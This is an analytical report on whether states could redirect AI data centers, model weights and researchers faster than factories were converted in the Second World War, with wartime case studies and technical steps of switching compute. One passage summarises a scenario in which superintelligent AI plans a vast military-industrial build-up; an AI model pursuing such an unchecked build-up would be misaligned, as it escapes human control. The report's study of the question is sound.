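# Could states redirect AI computing and researchers faster than factories were converted for war?

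## The comparison and the two arguments it has produced

During the Second World War, governments converted civilian factories to make weapons. Plants that had built cars began to build tanks, trucks, guns and aircraft engines, and the change took from weeks to years. On the eve of the war, the American car industry worked almost entirely for civilian buyers, so it had to convert its factories or build new ones before it could take on defense work. Between July 1940 and July 1945, the United States built 88,410 tanks and 296,429 aircraft, according to *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a US defense think tank.

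Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether a state could redirect AI companies' data centers, trained models and research staff in an emergency, much as states converted factories for war. One argument is that this would take far less time than converting factories, because a computer can be put to a new use by changing its software. The opposing argument is that it would take longer, because private companies own the machines, essential parts come from abroad, and few people know how to train the best models.

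### Conversion, expansion, requisition and redirection

Accounts of wartime mobilization often run together several kinds of change that take very different amounts of time.

Conversion means changing a plant's tools, layout and workforce so that it makes a different product, as when a car factory replaces its assembly line with heavy machine tools and retrains its workers to make tanks. Expansion means adding capacity by building new plants or data centers. According to Assembly Magazine, Consolidated Aircraft, which designed the B-24 bomber, lacked the methods for high-volume production, and Ford built a new plant for the aircraft at Willow Run, Michigan.

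In a requisition, a state takes control of working property to use it largely as it is. The US government did this to the country's railways in December 1917 and ran them with the same trains, track and crews. Redirection means putting existing computers, models or staff to a different task, whoever owns them. For example, a company can redirect a hall of computers from answering chatbot questions to searching government software for security flaws, without moving any machines. A state can requisition a data center and then redirect it, or it can leave the data center with its owner and order the work.

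According to Wanek, wartime military trucks and jeeps came mostly from converted plants, munitions needed new ones, and tanks and aircraft needed both. The fair comparison for a new bomber plant is a new data center. Comparing it with switching an existing data center to other work sets expansion against redirection, which makes AI look faster than a fair comparison would.

### What a state would redirect, and how to time it

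The machines are mostly accelerators, chips for AI calculation such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They are used for training, which produces or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model to answer requests or do tasks. Training produces the model weights, a file of numbers without which nobody can run the model. The question also concerns people, above all the research staff of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

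Throughout this report, lead time means the time from the decision to act to the first useful output. Time to full output is a separate figure and usually much longer, because a plant finishes its first tank long before it reaches its planned rate of production.

The lead time of a large undertaking depends on its critical path, the chain of dependent steps that takes longest. Suppose a government wants a company's model running on its own machines (the figures here are invented). The legal order takes 20 days, and copying the weights, which cannot begin before the order, takes one. Meanwhile technicians need 45 days to secure the government's site. Testing takes five days and can start only when the weights have arrived and the site is ready. Then

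lead time = max(20 + 1, 45) + 5 = 50 days.

The critical path runs through the site, so copying the weights a hundred times faster would not shorten the whole process by even an hour. In much of the disagreement over AI mobilization, people point to a very fast or very slow step without showing that it lies on the critical path.

### Who draws the comparison, and for what

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison explicitly. It is a scenario of the coming years built around a fictional American developer, OpenBrain. In one of its two endings, superintelligent AI (AI far beyond the best humans in every field) plans a military and industrial build-up in special economic zones with little red tape. The scenario describes how the United States and other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks, redirected raw materials and rerouted transport,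 and it forecasts "something similar, except faster". In this forecast, existing factories first make robots, which help build better factories, which make better robots. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million new robots a month.

In the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the conversion would go about five times faster than it did historically. They call this a reasonable guess, but say they are very uncertain and give no calculation. The other ending of *AI 2027* gives slightly more basis for its estimate. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so a developer that bought and converted a tenth of the car factories might make 100,000 robots a month. In that ending, the conversion is faster because AI systems manage the work. They tell workers through their phones which piece to install where, and track every supplier's deliveries at the same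 time.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, use the same history but assume that human managers are in charge. They compare how fast output grew before and after sudden surges in demand. American fighter production, for example, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold. Across the most comparable cases, which include drones for the war in Ukraine, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by about 1.4 to 2.2. They estimate that refitting a US car plant today takes 6 to 10 months. If demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027, they regard 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 as clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million as plausible. The million a month in *AI 2027* covers every new kind of robot, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they still differ greatly,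 mostly because *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligence runs the factories. A participant in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, expects even slower growth, with 10 to 20 years between a working humanoid prototype and hundreds of millions of robots.

Other writers compare AI mobilization to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the war. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program on that model to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) take the phrase to mean a project that the government starts, that pools private AI resources such as computing power, and that spends a share of national income on computing similar to that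 of the Manhattan Project (0.4 percent at its peak) or the Apollo moon program (0.8 percent). Jake Kwon, an Army general, and Benjamin Jensen focus on physical construction in *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Army engineers set up the wartime sites at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years, and Kwon and Jensen want the Army to help build and guard data centers and power plants now.

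Nearly all of this concerns making new things, such as robots, power plants or data centers, while the question here is about redirecting computing and researchers that already exist. Denain and Rivière touch on this difference when they write that software can spread almost at once but every robot must be manufactured. A slow robot build-up and a fast wartime tank program are therefore both poor evidence of how quickly states could redirect existing resources.

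There are partial exceptions. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American computing power under one organization, with little other help, would bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. In the less catastrophic ending of *AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets him put defense orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities. He effectively shuts down the AI projects of the five trailing US companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 percent. Another 20 percent is also in the United States, but the project cannot easily use it because it is in small scattered clusters, runs critical applications, or would be too hard to bring up to the security standard.

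In the scenario, China makes the same move by decree, and more gradually. At first its companies pool only ideas, because they are busy finishing work already running on their machines. By the end of the year they share model weights and divide tasks across their data centers. Both episodes are fiction. They show which frictions a group of fairly bullish forecasters thought they had to include, but they prove nothing about real lead times.

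Governments have meanwhile begun to press developers over existing models. ExoBrain (2026), a weekly newsletter, reported that the Pentagon had given Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, until February 27 to allow unrestricted military use of Claude, and had threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act. When Anthropic planned to widen access to its Mythos model from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, it also worried that too little computing power would remain for government customers, which Anthropic denied. Later in 2026, the federal government banned foreigners from using the public version, Claude Fable 5, a move that the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, called chaotic. A dispute over who gets the capacity of a finished model is much closer to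 redirection than anything in the robot forecasts.

### The two arguments

Both arguments below are reconstructions, and neither appears in this form in the works above. Their premises come from remarks scattered through those works and from the wartime record.

The argument that redirection would be **faster** than wartime conversion:

1. Accelerators can change task without anyone rebuilding them, whereas a car plant needs new tools before it can make tanks.
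2. Model weights are a file, so a state can have a second copy while the first stays in use.
3. The people who operate the data centers and models stay in place, so nobody has to recruit and train a new workforce.
4. A government can bring the owners to comply quickly, by law, by payment or by giving them a part in the project.
5. Redirection therefore skips the slowest steps of conversion, and its lead time is shorter.

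The argument that it would be **slower**:

1. Owners can refuse an order or fight it in court.
2. Some of the data centers, and many of the parts that all of them need, lie in other countries.
3. The expertise sits in a small number of people who may not follow the work into a government project. Much of it is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and have not fully written down.
4. A wartime factory received a design to build. For the AI system that a state would want in an emergency, no settled design exists.
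5. These delays therefore outweigh the time that redirection saves on tools, and its lead time is longer.

The lists directly contradict each other only on the owners and the staff. Their other claims could all be true. For example, a state might switch chips to a new task in an afternoon, while a lawsuit delayed the whole effort for a year. The argument that redirection would be faster works only if its four premises cover every step that determines how long the effort takes, and nothing in it shows that they do.

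The argument that redirection would be slower also has a gap. It holds only if the obstacles to redirection cause longer delays than those of the 1940s did, and several of the obstacles are the same. Wanek names three that held up the American car industry. No agency could override the companies' financial interests in peacetime, suitable factory space and machine tools were lacking, and the military kept changing its requirements and designs. Carmakers' sales were recovering after the Depression, so they were reluctant to give up a profitable business, and in 1940 only 8 percent of their workforce had moved to defense work. The wartime lead times therefore already include delays from reluctant owners and changing designs. Redirection largely avoids the shortage of tools, which supports the argument that it would be faster.

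The premise about foreign supply is harder to dismiss. It has a wartime parallel in rubber. According to Denain and Rivière, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. But a state that redirects chips already on its soil needs new ones only for repairs and growth, so the premise matters most in a long emergency.

Either side can cite the same scenario, *AI 2027*, on the question of the owners. Its forced sale goes through because the companies' leaders bring no lawsuits, accept token payments and receive posts in the merged project. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in another note that a forced sale would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the leaders resisted. Elsewhere in the scenario, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off after intense protests by employees. The speed of the takeover therefore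 depends on assumed consent, and the forecast offers little guidance on what would happen without it.

Much also depends on what the state wants. If it wants an existing model to do a different job, the missing design hardly matters and the ease of copying weights matters a lot. If it wants a better model than anyone has, a copy of the current one is only a starting point, and researchers become the scarce resource. Kwon and Jensen are comparatively relaxed even about this case. They argue that the present race relies on known mathematics and model architectures, and that progress comes from refinement, chips and scale, spread over a network of firms.

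### Fast enough for what?

Even if states could redirect AI computing and researchers faster than factories were converted in the 1940s, that may not be fast enough. The question is of interest partly because of the idea of an AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, with AI systems doing more and more of the research themselves. A government that acted only once a takeoff had begun would face time pressure that governments did not face when they converted factories to build tanks.

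The wartime comparison also applies to a later stage than the one at which states would have to redirect computing and researchers. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, written for Astral Codex Ten by a co-author of the scenario, separates limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as the time it takes to build factories. Converted car plants would ease the limits on automation, while redirecting accelerators would affect AI progress itself, which comes earlier. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, runaway growth in physical production starts after runaway growth in machine intelligence and is slower at first.

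The "AI R&D progress multiplier" in *AI 2027* can be used to quantify the time pressure. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a developer makes as much progress in algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. At a multiplier of *m*, a lead time of *L* months lets *m* × *L* months of ordinary algorithmic progress go by before the first useful output. Three months would be quick compared with refitting a car plant, but at a multiplier of 10 it would amount to two and a half years of research. Whether any realistic lead time is short enough depends on how steeply the multiplier rises, which is uncertain. *AI 2027* describes AI systems going from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task within a year, but considers it plausible that this could happen up to five times slower or faster.

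## How long wartime conversion took, and why

Converting most factories to war production took "anywhere from a few weeks to a good many months", according to the Office for Emergency Management's *Conversion* (1942), a US government booklet for the public. The range is wide because conversion covered very different jobs. A British maker of shoe eyelets switched to aircraft rivets with almost no new equipment. A British stove company that switched to grenades, land mines and shells could reuse almost nothing except its floor space and managers.

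Charles Hitch, an economist who advised the American envoy in London, gave both examples at a conference in Washington in February 1942. *Converting Industry* (1942) is the War Production Board's transcript of the conference. The Board had taken charge of American war production in January, and it invited trade magazine editors to the conference so that they would press manufacturers to convert.

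### From contract to full output

A conversion began with a contract, and even deciding what a plant should make took time. Philip Reed, who ran the Board's industry branches, said that officials first estimated how little of an industry's normal product the country could live on, and how much machinery this would free. They then looked for a weapon, or a part of one, that suited the machinery, and introduced the manufacturers to the army and navy buyers, who alone could sign contracts. The Board had tried this the week before with four industries, including makers of typewriters and laundry machines, but Reed admitted that the meetings had achieved far less than he had hoped. He thought the quickest first step was to give more work to companies that already had war contracts.

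A manufacturer received drawings with its contract and had to break the product down into parts and decide which it could make. The British called this "exploding" a product. They divided a tank into about 25,000 pieces of 5,000 different kinds and displayed them so that firms could choose which to make. One American motor company with a contract for automatic guns did only 7 percent of the work in its own plant and left the rest to smaller shops.

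The next step was a survey of machine tools, the powered machines that cut, drill, grind and press metal. Customers had already claimed the ones that the United States would build in 1942, so Reed's staff had to search existing factories and combine equipment from several companies into a working set. Britain took a regular census of its machine tools. In the London area, local exchanges tracked the load on each firm's machines and passed work from overloaded shops to idle ones.

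Then the plant had to retool. Toolmakers designed and built new dies, which shape metal in a press, and new jigs and fixtures, which hold a part and guide the cutting tool. Other workers rearranged the machines. Toolmakers were scarce, and at least one case suggests that their number limited how fast plants could retool. A large American washing-machine company that switched to making bomber parts retooled in a third of the usual time, because the city's schools had trained extra machinists and 16 tool shops in the region shared the work.

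Workers could be retrained at the same time. Welders from car-body plants needed three to six weeks to qualify to weld the stainless steel used in aircraft exhausts. Some employers trained almost everyone from scratch. The manager of a Texas shipyard that was about a year and a half old doubted that more than 100 of his 6,500 construction workers had ever been in a ship plant before.

According to George Mulligan, one of the Board's conversion specialists, carmakers built their first tanks largely in their tool rooms, where they normally made their own tools, while they were still rearranging the plant for mass production. A first tank therefore showed only that a company could follow the drawings and work precisely enough.

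The fastest way to get more weapons did not require conversion. Donald Nelson, the Board's chairman, told the editors that the best immediate way to increase output was to run second and third shifts on machines already tooled for war work.

### Why some machines moved easily and others did not

Reed warned the editors that switching machinery to war work was harder than it sounded, because "by and large, the tools aren't adapted for the work". The difficulty depended largely on whether a machine was general-purpose or special-purpose.

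A lathe is a general-purpose machine. It can turn almost any round part that fits, and an operator switches products by mounting a different piece of metal and changing the cutter. A cash-register company reinforced its 35-year-old belt-driven machines and used them to make parts for gun magazines. Typewriter factories had milling and profiling machines, which cut flat and curved surfaces, and the Board wanted these machines for making rifles, pistols and machine guns.

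A special-purpose machine does one operation on one part very fast. A car plant might have a machine that drills every hole in an engine block at once. Because its drills are fixed in position, it saves time on every block of that design but is useless for a block of a different design.

The American car industry had invested heavily in highly specialized machines, which made its plants very productive in peacetime but slow to convert. The Office for Emergency Management estimated that about a quarter of the industry's facilities were already making military vehicles similar to its normal products, while another quarter consisted of specialized machinery that could not do war work. The remaining half needed extensive retooling and additional machines before it could start. British carmakers sold fewer cars and had standardized them less, so highly specialized machines had not been worth buying,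 and their plants converted much more easily.

Precision was a further obstacle. Geschelin (1942), in *Conversion for War*, a paper for the Society of Automotive Engineers, compared the Allison aircraft engine with the engine of a Cadillac car:

| Part | Cadillac car engine | Allison aircraft engine |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting rod, which joins a piston to the crankshaft | 25 operations | 93 operations |
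| Crankshaft | 62 operations | 80 operations |
| Cylinder block | 1 piece | 17 pieces |

Suppose, as a simplification, that every operation takes the same time and that a line has one machine for each. If the 25 machines that made car rods had to perform 93 operations per rod, they would turn out about 27 percent (25/93) as many rods as before, even if every machine could do the new work. The crankshaft line would turn out about 78 percent (62/80) as many crankshafts. Because an engine needs both parts, the shortage of rods would limit engine output until the plant found dozens of extra machines, which were almost impossible to buy in 1942.

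Some manufacturers avoided the problem by changing the product to suit their machines. A company that pressed a million metal handbag frames a week wanted to make a device for loading a rapid-fire gun. The design called for a casting that had to be milled and ground, but the company had no milling or grinding machines. It redesigned the device in pressed steel, at half the weight, and the new version passed the army's tests. British firms also found a way to make certain naval and land mines from cold metal instead of the hot metal manufacturers had always used. These changes depended on the buyer accepting a different design.

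### Lead times on record

Sir Clive Baillieu, head of the British Raw Materials Mission, also spoke at the Washington conference. In 1941, he said, Britain was short of milling cutters, the toothed cutting tools used in milling machines. Officials chose a ladies' shoe factory to make them. Experts thought the country would be lucky to have the factory in production within a year, but the first batch of cutters came out 37 days later. Baillieu also reported that Britain had converted two-thirds of its car industry's capacity in the first 11 months of the war to make army trucks, scout cars, and aircraft engines and components.

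Baillieu's speech, "Convert or Perish", was meant to urge Americans to convert, so he had good reason to pick his best case. He claimed that it had been repeated thousands of times within six months, but he gave no comparable dates for any other plant. Milling cutters are also much smaller and simpler than tanks. Britain was already keeping a list of factories that were not doing war work, so the 37 days probably leave out much of the search for a suitable plant. The figure for the car industry is a share of capacity, so it does not show how much the converted plants produced, and it includes army trucks, which differ little from civilian ones.

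Hitch was less enthusiastic at the same conference. Until the Dunkirk evacuation in mid-1940, he said, Britain had relied mainly on new factories, and most British officials believed they had converted "too little and too late".

The table compares these cases with American ones. Baillieu's speech is the source for the British plants, the Office for Emergency Management for the freight-car plant, and Wanek for the share of the US car industry in defense work.

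| Case | Decision or start | First output | Large-scale or full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| British shoe plant, converted to milling cutters | Choice of the plant, 1941 | 37 days | 3,000 a week a few weeks later; 8,000 a week by February 1942 |
| Disused US freight-car plant, converted to ship sections | Lease, March 1941 | Work began in June; first complete ship before Christmas, about 9 months | One ship a week by early 1942, about a year |
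| British car industry, converted | Outbreak of war, September 1939 | No single date | Two-thirds of capacity after 11 months |
| US car industry, converted and expanded | Rearmament drive, mid-1940 | No single date | 95 percent in defense work by July 1942, about 2 years |
| The same industry, timed from the halt of civilian cars | Order of January 1942 | Defense work up 46 percent within two months | 95 percent in defense work after about 6 months |
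| Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, newly built | Groundbreaking, spring 1941 | First complete bomber in September 1942, about 17 months | About one bomber an hour in 1944, roughly 3 years |

The US car industry appears twice because its conversion time depends so much on the starting date chosen. By the summer of 1940 the government had begun to seek weapons on a large scale, but the carmakers went on selling cars. In April 1941 William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who now ran defense production, proposed that they cut car production by 20 percent for six months from August. They largely agreed, partly because the cut applied to a year of record output, so they would lose few sales. The three biggest companies accepted a cut of 21.5 percent, medium-sized ones 15 percent, and small ones no cut. A rival agency then announced a mandatory 50 percent cut without consulting Knudsen's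 staff. After a long argument, Knudsen ordered a 43 percent cut over the year to July 1942.

This gradual approach ended after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. At its first meeting, in January 1942, the War Production Board ordered carmakers to stop making passenger cars once they had filled that month's quotas, and the last cars left the lines in early February. Wanek reports that about 95 percent of the industry was in defense work by July.

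Refitting a typical plant probably took between six months and two years. The two-year figure includes a long political delay, when nobody had told the companies to stop making cars, and the six-month figure leaves out the factories and tools they had been preparing since 1940. Denain and Rivière's estimate of 6 to 10 months for a US car plant today is in the same range. Even in July 1942, most of the growth in production was still to come. American munitions production as a whole did not peak until November 1943, 22 months after the order to stop making cars.

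Expansion could take much longer. Willow Run took roughly three years to reach full output, partly because of housing. The plant stood in open country outside Detroit, and Ford struggled to find and keep workers there. Hitch described the same problem in Britain, where the government had put many new factories in places that lacked homes and transport for the staff. A converted plant's workers usually lived nearby already.

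### The dispute over the Reuther plan

In December 1940, a year before the car industry converted, Walter Reuther argued that it could already do so. Reuther was a toolmaker who had become a leader of the United Automobile Workers. In his radio address *More Airplanes for Defense* (Reuther, 1940), he claimed that the industry used only half of its capacity over a year and that the idle half could build 500 fighter planes a day. He said this would take six months of preparation, compared with 18 months to two years for new aircraft plants.

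Reuther said that giant presses at a car-body plant in Cleveland stood idle half the time, and that Chevrolet's forge in Detroit ran at 60 percent of capacity even in the busy season. He said the forge could produce the forgings for 500 planes a day and still supply a million cars a year. If the companies put off their new models, their toolmakers would be free to prepare for aircraft production. He proposed that a joint board of government, management and labor survey the plants and assign each one the parts that suited it.

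The companies said that only 10 to 15 percent of their facilities were suitable for defense production, while the union said that 85 percent of the companies' machinery could be converted. *The Strange Story of the Reuther Plan* (Clark, 1942), an article in Harper's Magazine, gives both figures.

Some of the technical objections were strong. The union's own list included a New York Times report that the hammers used to forge car-engine parts struck a 12,000-pound blow, while aircraft-engine parts needed a 40,000-pound blow. Business Week reported that machining accounted for only a small part of the hours needed to build an airplane. If that was right, using idle machines could not speed up production much. Aluminum was another worry.

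Charles Wilson, the president of General Motors, made the companies' case when he debated Reuther before the press in March 1942. According to the transcript filed with the newspaper report *Conversion Policy Is at Issue* (1942), Wilson said that very few of the heavy presses could be used for aircraft. He also objected that the plan had never specified the plane's size, armament, engine power or even whether the engine would be cooled by air or liquid, and the armed forces wanted dozens of different types of plane.

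Clark thought it was nonsense to argue over what percentage of the industry's machinery could be converted until the army and navy ordered something definite. If they had wanted millions of trucks, practically all of it would have been convertible, but converting it to make machine guns would have been much harder. It was also unclear whether Reuther was counting the machines or the tools mounted in them. A press that stamps car doors may well be able to stamp wing panels, but it would need a different die.

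Clark, however, thinks the plan failed because the companies opposed it, not because it was vague. They were fierce competitors, and they did not want to pool their equipment and engineering secrets in peacetime or share management with a union. Through 1941 they mostly offered to organize new plants instead. Ford began Willow Run and an aircraft-engine factory, Chrysler built a tank arsenal for the government, and Hudson built a naval ordnance plant. Of the three largest companies, only General Motors converted any existing space, and not much of it. In October 1941 a senator complained that the country had produced five million automobiles in the past year but only 5,000 combat planes.

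That same month Alex Taub, a British automotive engineer, told a congressional committee that the industry now freely admitted that it could use 50 percent of its facilities for defense, and perhaps 70 percent in some areas. The machines had hardly changed since December 1940, but the government had begun to restrict car production, so the earlier figure of 10 to 15 percent must have reflected what the companies wanted to do as well as what they could do. In 1942 the Office for Emergency Management estimated that three-quarters of the facilities were in military production or could join it after retooling, which was closer to the union's figure.

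Reuther's target of 500 aircraft a day looks much less realistic. The whole country averaged about 160 a day from July 1940 to July 1945, and only about 300 in its best month, March 1944. Many of these were heavy bombers, which took far more work than the fighters he had in mind, so a simple count is somewhat unfair to him. But Clark, who admired Reuther, called the target ridiculous because Detroit lacked some of the necessary machine tools and skills. When Ford began to make aircraft engines under license, in a plant designed for the purpose, car workers struggled with the narrow tolerances in early test runs. Nobody tried the whole plan, so the claim that it would need six months was never tested. On the evidence, Reuther was roughly right about how much of the industry could do some kind of war work and far too optimistic about airplanes.

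### Educational orders

The government had one way to shorten lead times before the war. A 1938 law let the army and navy place educational orders, small contracts through which a company learned to make a particular weapon. The company had to study the design, suggest changes that would make mass production easier, obtain the equipment it needed, and prove that its methods worked. Companies did not have to bid for these contracts. The War Department had also surveyed about 25,000 private plants and judged about 10,000 of them suitable for war production.

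Winchester, the gunmaker, received an educational order for the M1 rifle and, according to Wanek, estimated that the order would let it begin full-scale production a year earlier. This was the company's own estimate, and it can't be checked against how long Winchester would have taken without the order. It is still plausible that the order saved time, because full-scale production had to wait for drawings, tool design and trial production, and the company had completed much of this work before anyone needed rifles in quantity. The work itself took no less time, but the part already done no longer added to the lead time.

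Winchester already made guns, so it had less to learn than a carmaker would have. The orders were also far too small to create the capacity the war required. They saved time on learning how to make a weapon, but the country still had to find or build most of the factories afterward.

### What the change cost in productivity

Baillieu told the Washington conference that most converted British plants had astonished officials, and that hundreds of them were outperforming established arms makers. But the economist Alexander Field argues in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that productivity in American manufacturing fell during the war. He measures total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labor and capital together.

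In Field's account, this is compatible with the well-known learning curves of the period, in which workers needed far fewer hours for the hundredth ship or bomber than for the first. Manufacturers improved quickly at each new product, but they had abruptly switched from goods they made very well to goods they had little experience making. Shortages of materials also left plants and workers idle, and firms hoarded supplies because they feared the next shortage. Total output rose enormously because the country put so many more people and machines to work.

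Field's evidence is stronger than Baillieu's selected successes because it covers a whole economy, though it depends on how statisticians value weapons that had no ordinary market price. Remarks from the time also support Field. Hitch described the British aim after Dunkirk as to get the job done quickly, "however inefficiently", and the government paid inexperienced firms substantially more than specialists for the same product. Spreading production across many small shops raised the cost of some finished goods by as much as 10 percent, because the parts needed extra transport, supervision and inspection. A plant could therefore begin useful work within weeks or months but still do it worse than a specialist for a long time.

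### Railways that changed hands in days

All of these cases involved a new product. Requisition, which involves no new product, can be far faster, as it was in two railway takeovers in the First World War.

The British government took control of nearly all the country's railways on August 4, 1914, the day it declared war. The companies kept their staff and property, and the state guaranteed their profits at the prewar level. A committee of the companies' general managers ran the network. Within a week, trains were carrying the army to the port of Southampton, and by the end of the month about 670 trains had taken some 118,000 men there.

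The lead time was so short because of long preparation. Parliament had passed the necessary law in 1871, the managers' committee had existed since 1912, and planners had worked out the military timetables in advance. Railway staff were also doing familiar work, carrying soldiers and horses with the engines and track they used for ordinary traffic.

The American takeover began almost as quickly but ran into more trouble. President Woodrow Wilson announced it on December 26, 1917, and it took effect two days later. By then the eastern railroads and their yards were jammed with loaded cars, because companies had sent war supplies to the ports faster than ships could take them away. The new federal administration could send freight by the shortest route regardless of who owned the line, share terminals and cut duplicate passenger trains, all of which competing companies had been reluctant to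 do.

The jam continued after the government took over the railroads. In mid-January 1918, during a very harsh winter, the government ordered most factories east of the Mississippi to close for five days to save coal and relieve the railroads. Traffic recovered only as spring came, and the better weather makes it hard to tell how much the takeover helped. Railroad workers had also been leaving for better-paid war jobs, so in May the administration granted large pay raises to keep the existing staff.

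The British and American governments both gained control of their railways within days and could immediately decide whose traffic went first. Britain got useful results just as fast because its railways had spare capacity and a plan for using it. The United States took over a network that was already overloaded, and government directives could not add tracks or engines to it. The first standard locomotive ordered by the federal administration left the factory only in July 1918, six months after the takeover.

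## Switching existing data centers to other work

The argument that redirection would be faster assumes that accelerators can switch tasks without being rebuilt. This is largely true of a single chip. An accelerator mainly multiplies large grids of numbers, and both training and inference consist mostly of such multiplications. It is therefore more like a general-purpose lathe than the special-purpose machines that made car plants slow to convert.

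But a data center also contains memory, storage and a network, and engineers have to prepare all of them for the new job. How long this takes depends on the job and the number of owners involved.

### The steps of a switch

Suppose one company wants to give part of its data center a new task. The times here are rough estimates, except where a company has published a figure.

Engineers first save and stop the old work. Machines that serve customers stop accepting requests and finish the ones they have, which takes minutes, or hours if the model is partway through a long task. For a training run, engineers save a checkpoint, which holds the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) and the other data the software needs to resume from the same point. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights might take up 16 terabytes.

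*Open infra index*, a catalog of software published by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, lists a read speed of 6.6 tebibytes a second for a storage system of 180 machines. At that speed, reading 16 terabytes takes little more than two seconds. Restarting a training run takes longer, because thousands of machines have to load their software and find their own part of the model, but a planned stop should still delay the run by minutes or hours, not days.

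Next, the operator reassigns the machines through the scheduler, the program that decides which job runs where. Giving the new job top priority takes minutes, once people have agreed whose work should stop. The new job then needs its software and data, which load in minutes if they are already on site. Data from elsewhere can take hours or days to arrive.

Engineers also have to check the network. In a large training run, the accelerators exchange results at every step and all wait for the slowest, so one faulty cable can hold up thousands of them. Testing a large group of machines that have never worked together can take days. Jobs in which each machine works alone barely need this check and can start within minutes. A large training run may need several days of restarts and repairs before it runs smoothly.

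Pooling the machines of several operators adds work at almost every step:

| Step | One operator | What pooling adds |
|---|---|---|
| Save and stop the old work | Minutes, or hours for long tasks | Each owner has to agree what to stop |
| Reassign the machines | Minutes | Days to set up accounts and access rights |
| Load software and data | Minutes on site; hours or days from elsewhere | Days to months to adapt software to unfamiliar chips and storage |
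| Check the network | Minutes for independent tasks; hours or days for a large training run | Links between sites may be too slow for joint training |
| Start | Minutes for independent tasks; days for a large run to settle | Faults are harder to trace across several companies |

Adapting software to the chips can take the longest. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips each need their own low-level code. Even the file that holds a model may differ from chip to chip. vLLM's *DeepSeek R1*, a guide to running DeepSeek's R1 model with the program vLLM, lists a version that needs eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and a compressed one that runs on four newer B200s. AMD has made another compressed version for its own chips. Other companies had already done this work for R1 because the model is public, but engineers might have to adapt a developer's private model during the emergency.

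Getting a model to run efficiently takes longer than getting it to run. In May 2025, about two months after DeepSeek described how it served its models, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* explained how an outside team had matched DeepSeek's performance on 96 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. The team may have begun earlier, so two months is only a rough guide. DeepSeek had also published the model and much of its method, an advantage that a government might lack. A state in a hurry could start sooner by accepting poor efficiency at first, but it would not reach full output any sooner. ByteDance Cloud Native's *How to Deploy DeepSeek‑R1 671B on AIBrix* claims that a ready-made platform cuts a deployment across several machines from weeks to hours, but this is a vendor's description of its own product.

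A company can overcome the differences between chips if it prepares for years. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and matches each job to the most suitable hardware. A state that redirected all of Anthropic's computing would benefit from that preparation. If the state tried to run Claude on another company's machines that used a different type of chip, it would have to repeat the preparation for that chip.

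In May 2026 SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, agreed to give Anthropic access to its Colossus 1 data center. According to IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026), the deal covered roughly 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, for training as well as inference. Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity ramped up, which suggests the handover took weeks to a couple of months. This was close to the easiest possible case for a switch, since both companies wanted the deal and Claude already ran on Nvidia GPUs.

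### Work that can be scattered and work that cannot

Small or distant sites are useful only for some kinds of work. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, are easy to spread across many sites because each machine or small group of machines holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own tasks. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, can run the same way, as can jobs in which one model writes training data for another.

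The sites then exchange little except text. In LMSYS's test, each machine with eight GPUs produced about 22,300 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. If a token takes up four bytes, 3,750 such machines, with 30,000 GPUs in total, would produce less than 3 gigabits of text a second. A single link of 100 gigabits per second could carry all of it.

Training a large model is much harder to divide between sites. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes training clusters at companies such as Google, Meta and xAI with tens or even hundreds of thousands of accelerators. These accelerators train one model together and must repeatedly combine their corrections to it. Suppose that two sites jointly train a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of R1, and that after every step each sends the other a two-byte correction for every parameter. Each site then sends about 1.3 terabytes, which takes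 107 seconds over a 100-gigabit link. If the calculation takes 20 seconds, the accelerators spend more than four-fifths of their time waiting. Engineers can compress the corrections or exchange them less often, so distance does not rule out joint training, but it would be better to have tried these methods before an emergency.

Reinforcement learning (RL) combines the two kinds of work. The model attempts tasks, and the training software strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Scattered machines can run the attempts, while a tightly linked cluster updates the model.

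Even scattered work can run only on machines with enough memory. At one byte per parameter, R1 takes up 671 gigabytes. A machine with eight H100 GPUs has 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory, so it cannot hold this version, but a machine with eight H200s has more than 1,100 gigabytes and can. The model can also be split across two H100 machines if the link between them is fast enough. Otherwise the operator has to compress the model further or use a smaller one.

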